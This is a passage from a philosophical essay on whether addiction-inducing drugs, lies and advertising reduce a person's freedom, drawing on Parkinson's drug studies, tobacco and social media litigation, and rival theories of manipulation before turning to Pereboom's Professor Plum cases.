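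Even if an addict can't refuse, it doesn't follow that she can't consent. A man in agony with a broken leg may be unable to turn down morphine, yet we don't usually think his agreement is worthless. He wants it for a good reason, and if the doctor said the injection would probably kill him, he might well refuse. So it seems more useful to ask how an addict's decision would change if the terms did. If she would refuse a much more dangerous trial, or one that required her to give up her children, her agreement is some evidence of what she thinks of this one, but it is very little evidence if she would accept any terms that included heroin.

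Edmund Henden's *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013) focuses on an addict's alternatives rather than the strength of her desire. Henden accepts that heroin addicts can resist their desire, but thinks we shouldn't presume that their consent to join a trial is voluntary. Years of poverty, isolation and failed attempts to quit may convince a patient that she has no acceptable alternative. If she joins for that reason, Henden doubts that she does so voluntarily, even though her craving didn't force her.

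This applies well beyond addiction. Cancer patients often agree to an operation because every alternative is terrible, and it would be perverse to refuse to operate for that reason. The worry is more serious if a patient is wrong about her alternatives. Suppose she believes that methadone doesn't work for her, when in fact her previous clinic always gave her too low a dose. Her doctor can correct that belief and discuss the trial with her when she is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal. These precautions make the decision more her own without requiring her to be free of the craving that the treatment is for.

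### Removed, harder or disowned

An addiction can affect a choice in several ways, and they don't always go together. It *removes* a choice if the person would fail even if she tried to refuse. It makes a choice *harder* if she could refuse only with effort or distress. And she *disowns* a choice if she acts on a motive that she doesn't want to be moved by. Here is how these might combine when Mara craves the tonic:

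| Mara's craving | Could she refuse this bottle? | Does she disown buying it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, and she enjoys it | Yes, easily | No |
| Strong, and she wishes it would go away | Yes, with a struggle | Yes |
| Irresistible, and she hates it | No | Yes |
| Irresistible, and she is glad of it | No | No |

The second row probably describes most addicted people who want to stop. There is little evidence that cravings commonly make a single refusal impossible, though this can't be ruled out for someone with a severe addiction at a bad moment. Cravings seem instead to make refusal harder. A person who could refuse a drink only by enduring three hours of misery still has that option, much as the robber's victim can still refuse to hand over her purse. But saying that the drinker is simply free to refuse leaves out the misery she would have to endure.

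How long Mara would have to abstain also matters. On Garnett's formula, she is free to do whatever she would do if she tried. She would probably succeed if she tried to leave this week's bottle on the shelf, but she might well fail if she tried never to drink the tonic again, whatever she resolved on the first day. So she can be free to refuse any particular bottle without being free to give up the tonic altogether. The second freedom is the one she wants, and it can grow if she gets treatment, avoids Ben's shop or has something better to do on the day she usually buys the tonic.

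## When someone else causes the craving

A drug can give a person a powerful new motive that nobody intended. Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat the resulting stiffness and slowness with dopamine agonists, which stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take these drugs develop binge eating or compulsive gambling, shopping or sexual behaviour. *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson's disease* (Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira, 2026) links these effects to the mesolimbic system, which on Robinson and Berridge's theory also produces the "wanting" in addiction.

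Weintraub, Koester and Potenza (2010), in *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, report a study of 3,090 patients called DOMINION. According to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four disorders. The raters didn't know which medicines each patient took. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* gives these early results:

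| Current disorder | Patients taking an agonist | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| At least one of the four | 17% | 7% |

DOMINION examined each patient only once, so it can't show that the drugs came before the disorders. Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes one of the agonists, paid for the study. A French study by Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues (2018) provides better evidence of cause because it followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years. Among patients with no disorder at the start, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 52% of the 260 who ever took an agonist developed a disorder. About 12% of the others did. The disorders gradually resolved in patients who stopped taking the drug. The risk also rises with the dose, according to *Non-motor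 symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study.

Doctors don't prescribe dopamine agonists to make patients gamble. If a patient on one loses his savings at a casino, hates what he is doing, and tries and fails to stop, he has lost some autonomy and some freedom of options, but the doctor who changed his motives isn't directing him. The manufacturer can still wrong him by keeping quiet about the danger. In 2012 a French appeals court ordered GlaxoSmithKline to pay about €197,000 to a patient who developed compulsive gambling and sexual behaviour on its agonist ropinirole before the leaflet warned of these effects. With a warning, he could have weighed the risk against easier movement, and his family would have known what to look out for.

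### Three Maras

Imagine three women called Mara who crave Ben's tonic equally strongly. Ben secretly drugged the first. The second got her craving from a migraine medicine that her doctor prescribed before anyone knew it was addictive, and the tonic happens to contain the same substance. The third read on the label that one customer in ten becomes dependent but tried the tonic anyway because nothing else had helped her migraines.

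On Garnett's formula, the two Maras are equally free to refuse a bottle, because each has the same chance of succeeding if she tries. The drugged Mara may be worse off in one way, because she doesn't know what is wrong with her. If she mistakes withdrawal headaches for migraines, she may drink more tonic to relieve them. But her ignorance causes this, and the second Mara would be just as ignorant if her doctor never found out about the medicine.

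The three Maras differ most clearly in their freedom from control, because the first is the only one Ben set out to steer by giving her a craving. But he can gain power over the other two as well. If he notices that the second Mara can't do without the tonic, he can exploit a craving he didn't cause by doubling the price, and she will probably pay. And if the first Mara starts buying the same drug from a cheaper and more scrupulous chemist, she escapes Ben's control but keeps the craving he gave her.

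The third Mara accepted a risk, which weakens her complaint against Ben but doesn't make it easier for her to stop. A climber who knew he might fall can't walk on a broken leg any better than one who was pushed. She also accepted only the risk she knew about. If Ben printed "one in ten" on the label when he knew that half his customers became dependent, her case is much closer to the first Mara's than she thinks.

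### The tobacco companies

Cigarette makers both lied about their product and designed it to keep people using it. The US government sued the largest of them in 1999, and in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for some fifty years about the harm smoking does. They had also denied that nicotine was addictive, although a lawyer for one of them, Brown & Williamson, had written privately in 1963 that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

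Kessler made separate findings about the cigarettes themselves, writing that the companies "manipulated the use of nicotine so as to increase and perpetuate addiction" (quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*). Tobacco contains nicotine naturally, so they didn't have to lace it as Ben laces his tonic. They controlled how much reached the smoker through their choice of leaf, filters and additives such as ammonia compounds. According to Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris*, a compilation from the opinion, they then falsely denied doing this.

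A lie about cancer or addiction could lead a teenager to start smoking, but the nicotine caused her craving. Twenty years later, she might know the truth and still need a cigarette within minutes of waking up.

With "light" cigarettes, the lies and the craving worked together. Small holes in the filter diluted the smoke, so a testing machine recorded less tar and nicotine. Smokers wanted their usual dose of nicotine, so they inhaled more deeply or covered the holes with their fingers. Kessler found that the companies knew these cigarettes were no safer and promoted them to keep worried smokers from quitting. A worried smoker with no craving could have stopped. For an addicted smoker, the craving made stopping unattractive, and the lie made light cigarettes look like a safer way to keep smoking.

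The court's remedies dealt mainly with the companies' lies and provided no treatment for addicted smokers. Kessler ordered corrective statements on five topics, which Public Citizen lists, including the addictiveness of nicotine and the companies' manipulation of cigarette design. She also banned words such as "mild" and "light", as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported. After the companies appealed and a long dispute over the wording, the statements finally began appearing in newspapers and on television in 2017. The government had also wanted the companies to pay for a national programme to help people quit. Kessler declined to order it because an appeals court had ruled that the law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations.

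### What the truth did for smokers

The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and health, to under 12% in 2022. Information surely contributed, since few people would have wanted to quit if they had thought smoking was harmless. But taxes, bans on smoking in public places and better treatments contributed too, so we can't tell from this decline alone how much difference the truth made.

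Using survey data, Brenna VanFrank and colleagues (2024), at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated that in 2022 about 68% of adult smokers wanted to quit, 53% had tried in the past year, and about 9% had succeeded. For most of these smokers, the main obstacle was no longer a lack of reasons to stop. Even so, if 9% quit for good every year, about 60% would have quit after a decade. The true figure may well be lower, because the people who find quitting easiest tend to quit first and some of them relapse.

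Regret is also very common among smokers. *The Near-Universal Experience of Regret Among Smokers in Four Countries* (Fong et al., 2004) reports a survey of more than 8,000 smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. About 90% agreed that they would not have started if they had to do it over again. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that smokers like smoking enough to accept the consequences. But a person can regret starting and still enjoy today's cigarette, and some may have given the answer they thought they should give. Regret also doesn't show whether a lie was to blame. Someone who knew the risks at sixteen and thought she would soon quit may regret starting as much as someone who believed an advertisement.

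Researchers can isolate the effect of nicotine by changing the amount in cigarettes without telling smokers how much they contain. Eric Donny and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 840 smokers, none of whom was planning to quit soon, to smoke either their usual brand or free cigarettes with various amounts of nicotine for six weeks. Participants didn't know how much nicotine was in the free ones. By the end, those given ordinary amounts were smoking about 21 a day, while those given the least were smoking about 15. So nicotine accounted for a good part of their smoking, but not all of it. Many participants also smoked ordinary cigarettes during the trial, which probably made the effect look smaller.

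### Desires that advertising creates

Most companies don't sell an addictive drug, but they can try to create demand by advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create the wants they satisfy, those wants can't justify production. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that, beyond a few basic needs, people owe nearly all their desires to others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, yet the desire to read them is neither trivial nor alien. He added that no single producer determines what people want, because so many compete to influence them.

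Robert Arrington made a related defence in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982). He thought that a desire is a person's own if she doesn't reject it on reflection, and that most people are content with what advertisements have led them to want. Roger Crisp objected in 1987 that persuasive advertising often hides what it is doing. If a man buys a car because an advertisement has led him, without his noticing, to associate it with power, he can't reflect on the real reason for his purchase.

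Hayek is right that a desire can come from someone else and still be one's own, as Buss argued against Herman. Crisp's objection still holds because it concerns the method used to create the desire. Even so, the man may stop wanting the car once someone explains the trick to him, while Mara, who was drugged, would still have her craving.

### Platforms on trial

Lawyers in the United States have sued social media companies in cases that resemble the tobacco case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and used to run to the school bathroom to check her "likes" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications.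 The companies pointed to abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve jurors consistently sided with KGM. They decided that the companies knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be, for children and failed to warn adequately. She won $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%. The court told jurors to disregard what she had seen on the platforms, because federal law protects companies from liability for what users post. Jurors had to find that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that she had a recognised addictive disorder or couldn't have stopped.

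In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies have appealed. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described a second Los Angeles case as only the second by individual plaintiffs to reach trial. Meta settled first, and the case ended during jury selection when Snap, the last defendant, settled at the start of November (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). This left KGM's as the only verdict in an individual's case.

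States have sued as well. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August, the judge in that case added $567 million and ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that Meta will appeal. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle 47 states' claims, ending a trial in Oakland early, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The states had accused Meta of deliberately addicting children and hiding it, but the settlement doesn't establish that they were right.

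People dispute whether "addiction" is the right word for this. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta executive told a Tennessee jury she couldn't rule it out but had seen evidence only of "problematic use". The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but has no such diagnosis for social media. If addiction is a strong and lasting motive that persists despite serious harm, KGM's account of her childhood fits, but most people's use doesn't. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood (2025) found that 18% of adult Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, while only about 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Getting users to think of their habit as an addiction also made them feel less in control of it. These findings are about adults and may not apply to children.

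At the Los Angeles trial, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song give one answer in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some smartphone users to cut down on social media for a few weeks, and these people still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is habit-forming. When the researchers let people limit their own future use, many did, and they spent less time on social media. The researchers estimated that failures of self-control cause about 31% of social media use, which is substantial but means that people would choose most of their use anyway.

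Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found another reason people stay on social media. College students would have wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for a month while other students kept using it, but on average they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. A student like this may feel no craving and stay only because leaving alone would cut her off from her friends. The obstacle to quitting is then her situation rather than her will.

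### Removing the obstacle

A smoker who already knows the truth may need treatment. Nicola Lindson and colleagues (2023), reviewing hundreds of trials, estimated that about 14 in every 100 people who take the drug varenicline quit for at least six months, compared with six in 100 who try without such help. Reducing the dose usually helps Parkinson's patients, according to the review *Progress of non‐motor symptoms in early‐onset Parkinson's disease*, though some may then move less easily. Information still matters because it tells people which treatment to seek. A patient who thinks he has simply become a reckless gambler may never mention the gambling to his neurologist.

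All three Maras would need the same treatment for their craving. But curing the first Mara wouldn't by itself free her from Ben, who could drug her again. Somebody would also have to stop him from lacing the tonic, or at least make him say what is in it.

Changing a product can help many people at once, including those who would never seek treatment, but it takes an option away from everyone who likes the product as it is. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a limit on nicotine that would make cigarettes minimally addictive or not addictive. Smokers would lose the cigarettes they now buy, but many would find it easier to quit.

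Meta's settlement with the states also relies on changes to the product, including, for children, a hard daily time limit, no notifications during school hours and less prominent "like" counts. Silencing notifications removes a trigger but leaves a child free to open the app when she chooses. A hard limit overrides her choice, which is easier to defend for a twelve-year-old than for an adult. Allcott and his colleagues gave adults a milder alternative by letting them set their own limits in advance. But a personal limit won't do much for a student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there, though a limit that applies to all of them might.

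## What lies and induced cravings have in common

Telling Mara the truth about the tonic could correct the false belief Ben gave her but leave her craving the tonic, and treatment could end the craving but leave the belief. So the lie and the craving may have nothing in common except that Ben uses both to sell bottles. But people readily call both of them manipulation, and they wouldn't usually say that of his honest demonstration. A theory that explained this difference might also explain why the lie and the craving make her less free.

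### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Such a theory could start from Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, corrupts a person's choice without interfering with her options. This is only roughly true of what Ben does, since his lie may stop Mara from finding relief elsewhere, and a severe craving may make her fail when she tries to refuse. Raz's claim also doesn't explain what corrupting a choice involves.

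A common answer is that manipulation bypasses reason, meaning it produces a motive or action without engaging the person's capacity to assess it. In an example Gorin borrows from Eric Cave, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre with a friend. Halfway there, he sets off her compulsive urge to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play. Ben's drug works in much the same way, because Mara's craving arises whether or not she judges the tonic worth having. But his lie doesn't bypass reason, since it would have no effect on someone who couldn't work out that a cure for migraines is worth buying.

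Many philosophers therefore say that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. This account covers the lie and the selective report, but it doesn't explain what bypassing and subverting have in common. Much innocent behaviour also bypasses reason. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that someone who dresses smartly for a job interview influences the interviewer without offering reasons, and hardly anyone calls that manipulation.

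One of Gorin's cases suggests the definition is also too narrow. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. To win her trust, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and claims she can easily check, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating her all along, even though he fully engaged her reason. If that is right, manipulation doesn't always make people less free, because it is hard to say what freedom she lost before he left.

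Another theory, from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as "hidden influence". A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this definition, deception is one kind of manipulation, since a liar hides that what he says is false. Ben also hides the drug and the nine unfavourable trials, but he is open about his demonstration and his price cut.

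On this account, manipulation can lead people towards ends they haven't chosen, and make them act for reasons that aren't really theirs. Susser and colleagues think it does some harm even when it helps. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit all her life and one day finds it gone. She would be glad, but she might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed her. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

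The main difficulty is that some manipulation is open. In an example from Cohen's earlier article, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep to himself. Samson knows what she is doing, and it usually works. Susser and colleagues say that people who notice an influence can take it into account like any other. They suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed, but Delilah needn't be trying to hide anything.

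Their reply works even less well for addiction, because knowing about an influence protects Mara only if she can then discount it. Secrecy explains how Ben got her to take the drug, but not why she keeps buying the tonic after she learns what he did.

### Trickery and pressure

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) comes closer to covering both influences. Noggle compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers. The main levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones relevant to her situation. Her desires should match her beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the circumstances and draw her attention to what matters most in them. Manipulation is the attempt to move someone away from these ideals.

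This explains how a person can manipulate someone without telling her anything false. Noggle imagines that Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack reminds her of it so that she will be too anxious to resist his choice. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with which family they should visit. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They made him want to move but gave him no reason to.

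Ben's lie gives Mara a false belief, and his drug gives her a desire that can persist even when she thinks she has most reason to stop. The selective report also misleads her. The honest demonstration moves her towards the ideals, and the price cut gives her a real reason to buy. For Noggle, whether an attempt to influence someone is manipulative depends on what the influencer takes the ideals to be, just as a statement is a lie because the speaker disbelieves it. So Ben doesn't manipulate Mara if he thinks his useless tonic works.

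But Ben may not be trying to give Mara a faulty desire. Klenk raises this problem in *Interpersonal Manipulation* with the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well, and if they choose for bad reasons, that is at most a side effect. Similarly, Ben needs Mara to want the tonic, but he doesn't need her to want it against her better judgement, and he would be happy if she thought it was good value. When he lies, by contrast, her false belief is his means of selling the tonic. Noggle could reply that Ben at least intends the craving to move her whatever she thinks, and that this is bad enough.

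In Cohen's main counterexample, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop. He then asks the father for money, knowing that the father already has his hand in his pocket and wants to set his children a good example. The father gives, as his own values recommend. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulates him without leading him astray. Some people will doubt that this is manipulation. If it is, it seems to reduce the father's freedom only a little, since he understands the request and responds to a real need.

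Other theories focus on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they place this between rational persuasion and coercion, because the patient isn't convinced but finds it awkward to refuse. Mara's craving also puts pressure on her, by making it unpleasant to go without the tonic, but Ben's lie does not.

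The amount of pressure is also a poor way to separate manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares two cases. In one, a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes. In the other, a rich man toys with him by offering a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, but people normally consider only the threat coercive.

If we take "bypassing" in its strict sense, the four theories classify Ben's methods as follows:

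| Ben's method | Bypasses reason? | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laced tonic | Yes | Until she finds out | Yes | Yes |
| Truthful demonstration | No | No | No | No |
| Selective report | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Price cut | No | No | No | No |

Joel Rudinow avoided choosing between such theories by defining manipulation as influencing someone either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both the lie and the drug, but it doesn't explain what they have in common.

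### Attempts at a single account

Noggle tries to answer that question with his more recent Mistake Account (2025). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, which he also wrote, the account defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be either adopting a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works only when the person gives in to it through weakness of will.

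This fits Ben's methods. The lie and the selective report mislead Mara about the tonic. The drug tempts her to buy the tonic when she thinks she shouldn't. If the honest demonstration or the price cut persuades her to buy a tonic that works, she makes no mistake.

Cohen objects that giving in to pressure can be sensible. In his example, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the one who wants to go calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that a trip is now better than disappointing them. This looks like manipulation, but the reluctant parent hasn't made a mistake.

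Addiction raises the same problem. Suppose going without the tonic would make Mara violently ill, and her sister is getting married tomorrow. Buying one more bottle may be the wisest thing she can do. Noggle might say that her mistake came earlier, when she accepted the free samples without knowing what was in them. But that mistake doesn't explain why her present situation is so constraining, since it would constrain her just as much if she had knowingly taken a reasonable risk of addiction.

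The strongest cravings are a further difficulty for the Mistake Account. We usually call someone weak-willed only if she could have resisted. If Mara's craving were irresistible, buying the tonic would be compulsion, not weakness of will, and the account might no longer apply. It would be strange if a craving and a lie had something important in common only while the craving was fairly mild.

Massimo Renzo (2025), whom the encyclopedia quotes at length, thinks instead that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Her agency is "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself" rather than bypassed. Ben's lie is an example, because Mara reasons well about how to relieve her migraines, and that reasoning takes her to his shop.

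Renzo's account also applies to the kindly pharmacist who gets Mara to take an effective medicine by calling it an old recipe from her grandmother's village. Mara has a reason to take the medicine, but that isn't why she takes it. Renzo argues that even a well-meaning manipulator imposes an end on the other person, that of achieving her own goal, when she should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

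The drug fits Renzo's account less well. Ben relies on some of Mara's practical abilities, since she has to remember when the shop opens and save money for the tonic. But he doesn't need her to consider whether the tonic is worth buying, and she is more likely to buy it if she doesn't. The drug interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons but makes little use of those efforts. A drug that made her reach for the bottle like a sleepwalker would make no use of them, so on Renzo's account it might not be manipulation, though it would leave her even less free.

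An objection in the encyclopedia is that anyone who explains freedom by responsiveness to reasons, including Renzo and Gorin, needs to specify which reasons they mean. Renzo can answer that Mara is trying to find out what would help her, and that Ben interferes with this by corrupting her evidence.

Gorin's own theory is that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". In the full definition, which Cohen quotes, one person manipulates another if he deliberately gets her to do something, without coercion, and any of these is true:

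- He thinks she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- He thinks she has sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates him.
- Her reason does motivate him, but he leads her to act on a different one.
- He uses a method that doesn't reliably track reasons, such as a framing effect.

The first condition covers the lie and the selective report, and the last covers the drug. But if Ben only wants money, the second condition covers the honest demonstration and the price cut as well. Most shopkeepers would then be manipulating their customers whenever they truthfully recommended something or held a sale. Gorin could accept this, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But if Ben manipulates Mara in all five versions, manipulation can't explain why she is less free in only some of them.

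Cohen gives a pair of cases to show that ulterior motives matter only sometimes. David tells Dina, truthfully, that she would meet useful people at a party. He hopes she will bring her friend, whom he wants to go out with. If Dina had asked for his advice, his motive would seem irrelevant. It looks more like manipulation if he approaches her with the advice, knowing that she is attracted to him. Cohen argues that nothing in Gorin's definition explains why this difference between the cases should matter, so we must already understand manipulation to apply the definition.

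He concludes that no definition works. In his view, "manipulation" is a cluster concept: we apply it to cases that sufficiently resemble clear examples, although no single feature is present in all of them. In doing so, we rely on the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. According to the encyclopedia, the relevant features include getting into someone's head, exploiting her weaknesses, concealing what one is doing and affecting her in ways she doesn't want. Ben's lie and his drug have most of these features, while his honest demonstration has hardly any.

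This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but it doesn't explain why Mara is less free. Cohen also denies that all deception is manipulation. A stranger asks a grumpy man waiting at a crossing whether the street leads to the market. The man knows it does, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He lies without trying to steer the stranger anywhere. If the stranger then takes the wrong street and never reaches the market, he may still lose an option. So even a perfect theory of manipulation wouldn't explain every way in which lies reduce freedom.

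### Whether anyone has to intend it

Noggle's 1996 theory and the hidden-influence theory both require the manipulator to have certain intentions. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that he intends to get his way and is reckless about how he does it. Klenk thinks manipulation is a kind of negligence. In his view, a manipulator doesn't choose his method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person, and he needn't want to mislead her.

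Suppose Ben tells Mara that the tonic cures migraines without checking whether it does. He isn't exactly lying, because he has no opinion about whether it is true. On Klenk's account he still manipulates her, since he says it only because it sells. The account fits the laced tonic even better, because Ben doesn't care whether her craving agrees with her judgement.

But Klenk also counts it as manipulation when a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. By the same reasoning, Ben manipulates Mara with an honest demonstration if he chose it only because it sold more bottles than a jingle. That may be a fair criticism of Ben, but his carelessness doesn't always make Mara less free. In this case, she has learned that the tonic works and can judge it for herself.

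Computer systems make the question of intention more pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a digital platform and keeps whatever increases a target measure, such as purchases. Suppose Ben uses one to recommend reviews on his website. Customers buy more when they see only favourable reviews, so the algorithm shows Mara only those. Nobody designed the system to mislead her, and Ben may not know that it does.

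Some philosophers would say this isn't manipulation because nobody intends it, while others would say manipulation doesn't require intention. The encyclopedia also mentions the intermediate views that a machine can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its designer manipulates by not taking enough care.

We can assess Mara's freedom without settling this. Her evidence is as misleading as it would be if Ben had picked the reviews by hand. Similarly, if the system's notifications gave her a compulsive habit of checking the site, the habit would be as hard to break as one that somebody had planned.

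Intention matters more for Mara's freedom from control. Ben wants her to buy the tonic and runs a system that makes this more likely, so he has control in Pettit's general sense. If he discovers what the system is doing and leaves it running, he is also choosing to keep her misinformed. If he never finds out, he is more like someone who makes an honest mistake, although he is to blame if he should have checked. If the unfavourable reviews had instead disappeared because of a fault in software that nobody was using to sell anything, Mara would be just as misinformed without being under anyone's control.

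### The case against a common feature

To buy the tonic for good reasons, Mara needs to have accurate beliefs about it and act on what she concludes from them. Ben's lie prevents her from having accurate beliefs, and a craving can prevent her from acting on her conclusions. Either problem can occur without the other, since someone with excellent self-control may believe the lie, and someone who craves the laced tonic may know everything about it.

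The strongest argument that lies and induced cravings have nothing important in common is that every proposed common feature is either too broad or too narrow. The proposal that both make Mara fail to respond to her reasons is too broad, because Ben's honest mistake and a craving from an unlucky prescription do that too. If we exclude these cases by requiring that someone deliberately cause the failure, we find something Ben's two tricks share. But we still haven't explained what a craving does to a person's freedom, because it can do the same thing when nobody intended it.

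Sophie Gibert makes a related argument about right and wrong. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some independent right, not simply because it is manipulation. If so, secretly drugging Mara might violate her right to control what enters her body, and lying to her might violate a right not to be defrauded. These would be two separate wrongs, and the fact that both acts are manipulative would not add a third.

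Even if much of this is right, lies and cravings still have something modest in common. Darkness and blindness both stop people from reading, because reading requires both light and sight. In the same way, lies and cravings can both break the connection between what Mara has reason to do and what she does, whereas an honest demonstration strengthens it. But honest mistakes can break that connection too, and not everyone will agree that the similarity concerns freedom. If autonomy only means making the choice one sees as justified, as Buss holds, Mara keeps it when she is deceived but loses it when she gives in to a craving against her judgement.

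If deception and addiction affect different kinds of freedom, we can't always say which leaves a person less free. If Mara's craving comes from a prescription, she is freer from control than if she believed Ben's lie, but less able to act on her own judgement.

An argument about one influence therefore doesn't settle the other. Someone who thinks addicts choose as freely as anyone else can still hold that Ben's lie subjects Mara to his will. One can also believe that a craving makes Mara less autonomous while thinking that a deceived person remains fully autonomous.

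## Whether it matters who put a motive there

Ben's drug and an unlucky prescription can give Mara the same craving, but only Ben's drug is part of someone's plan for her. Philosophers of free will extend this comparison by imagining manipulators who control a whole decision or a whole life. Most of them ask whether such manipulation is any worse than determinism, which also puts the ultimate causes of a person's choices outside her control. The answer matters for Ben's lie too, because if all choices fixed by outside causes are equally unfree, a choice fixed by the truth is no freer than one fixed by a lie.

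### Professor Plum

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that determinism leaves no room for free will. He describes four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills Ms. White for selfish reasons. As Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, summarises them, they are roughly these:

- Case 1: Neuroscientists can change Plum's brain states from a distance. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Otherwise he wouldn't have done so.
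- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
- Case 3: Rigorous training at home and in his community made Plum reason in this way.
- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true.

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that various compatibilists have proposed for free will. He wants to act on the desire that moves him, as Frankfurt's account requires. The killing fits his character, since he is often selfish, though he sometimes does what is right. He would also have refrained if his reasons had been different enough. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom adds a detail to show that the button doesn't produce an irresistible urge. The neuroscientists give Plum exactly 15 units of selfishness, the minimum needed to make him kill White. If Plum had just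 heard that a good journal had accepted his paper, the minimum would have been 16, and he would have spared White.

The argument runs as follows:

1. In Case 1, Plum is not free or morally responsible.
2. No difference between Cases 1 and 2, 2 and 3, or 3 and 4 can explain in a principled way why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. So Plum is not free or morally responsible in Case 4.

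Pereboom thinks the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases is that factors beyond his control determine his decision. He says it doesn't matter whether those factors include other people. Plum still wouldn't be responsible, he argues, if a machine that had come into existence by chance affected him in the same way.

### The goddess and the zygote

One objection to Case 1 is that the button interferes with Plum's thinking. Buckareff argues that the decision isn't Plum's own intentional action, because another agent steps into the process that produces it and guarantees the result. But his argument is only about Case 1, and Alfred Mele's *zygote argument* (2006) involves no interference with a living person.

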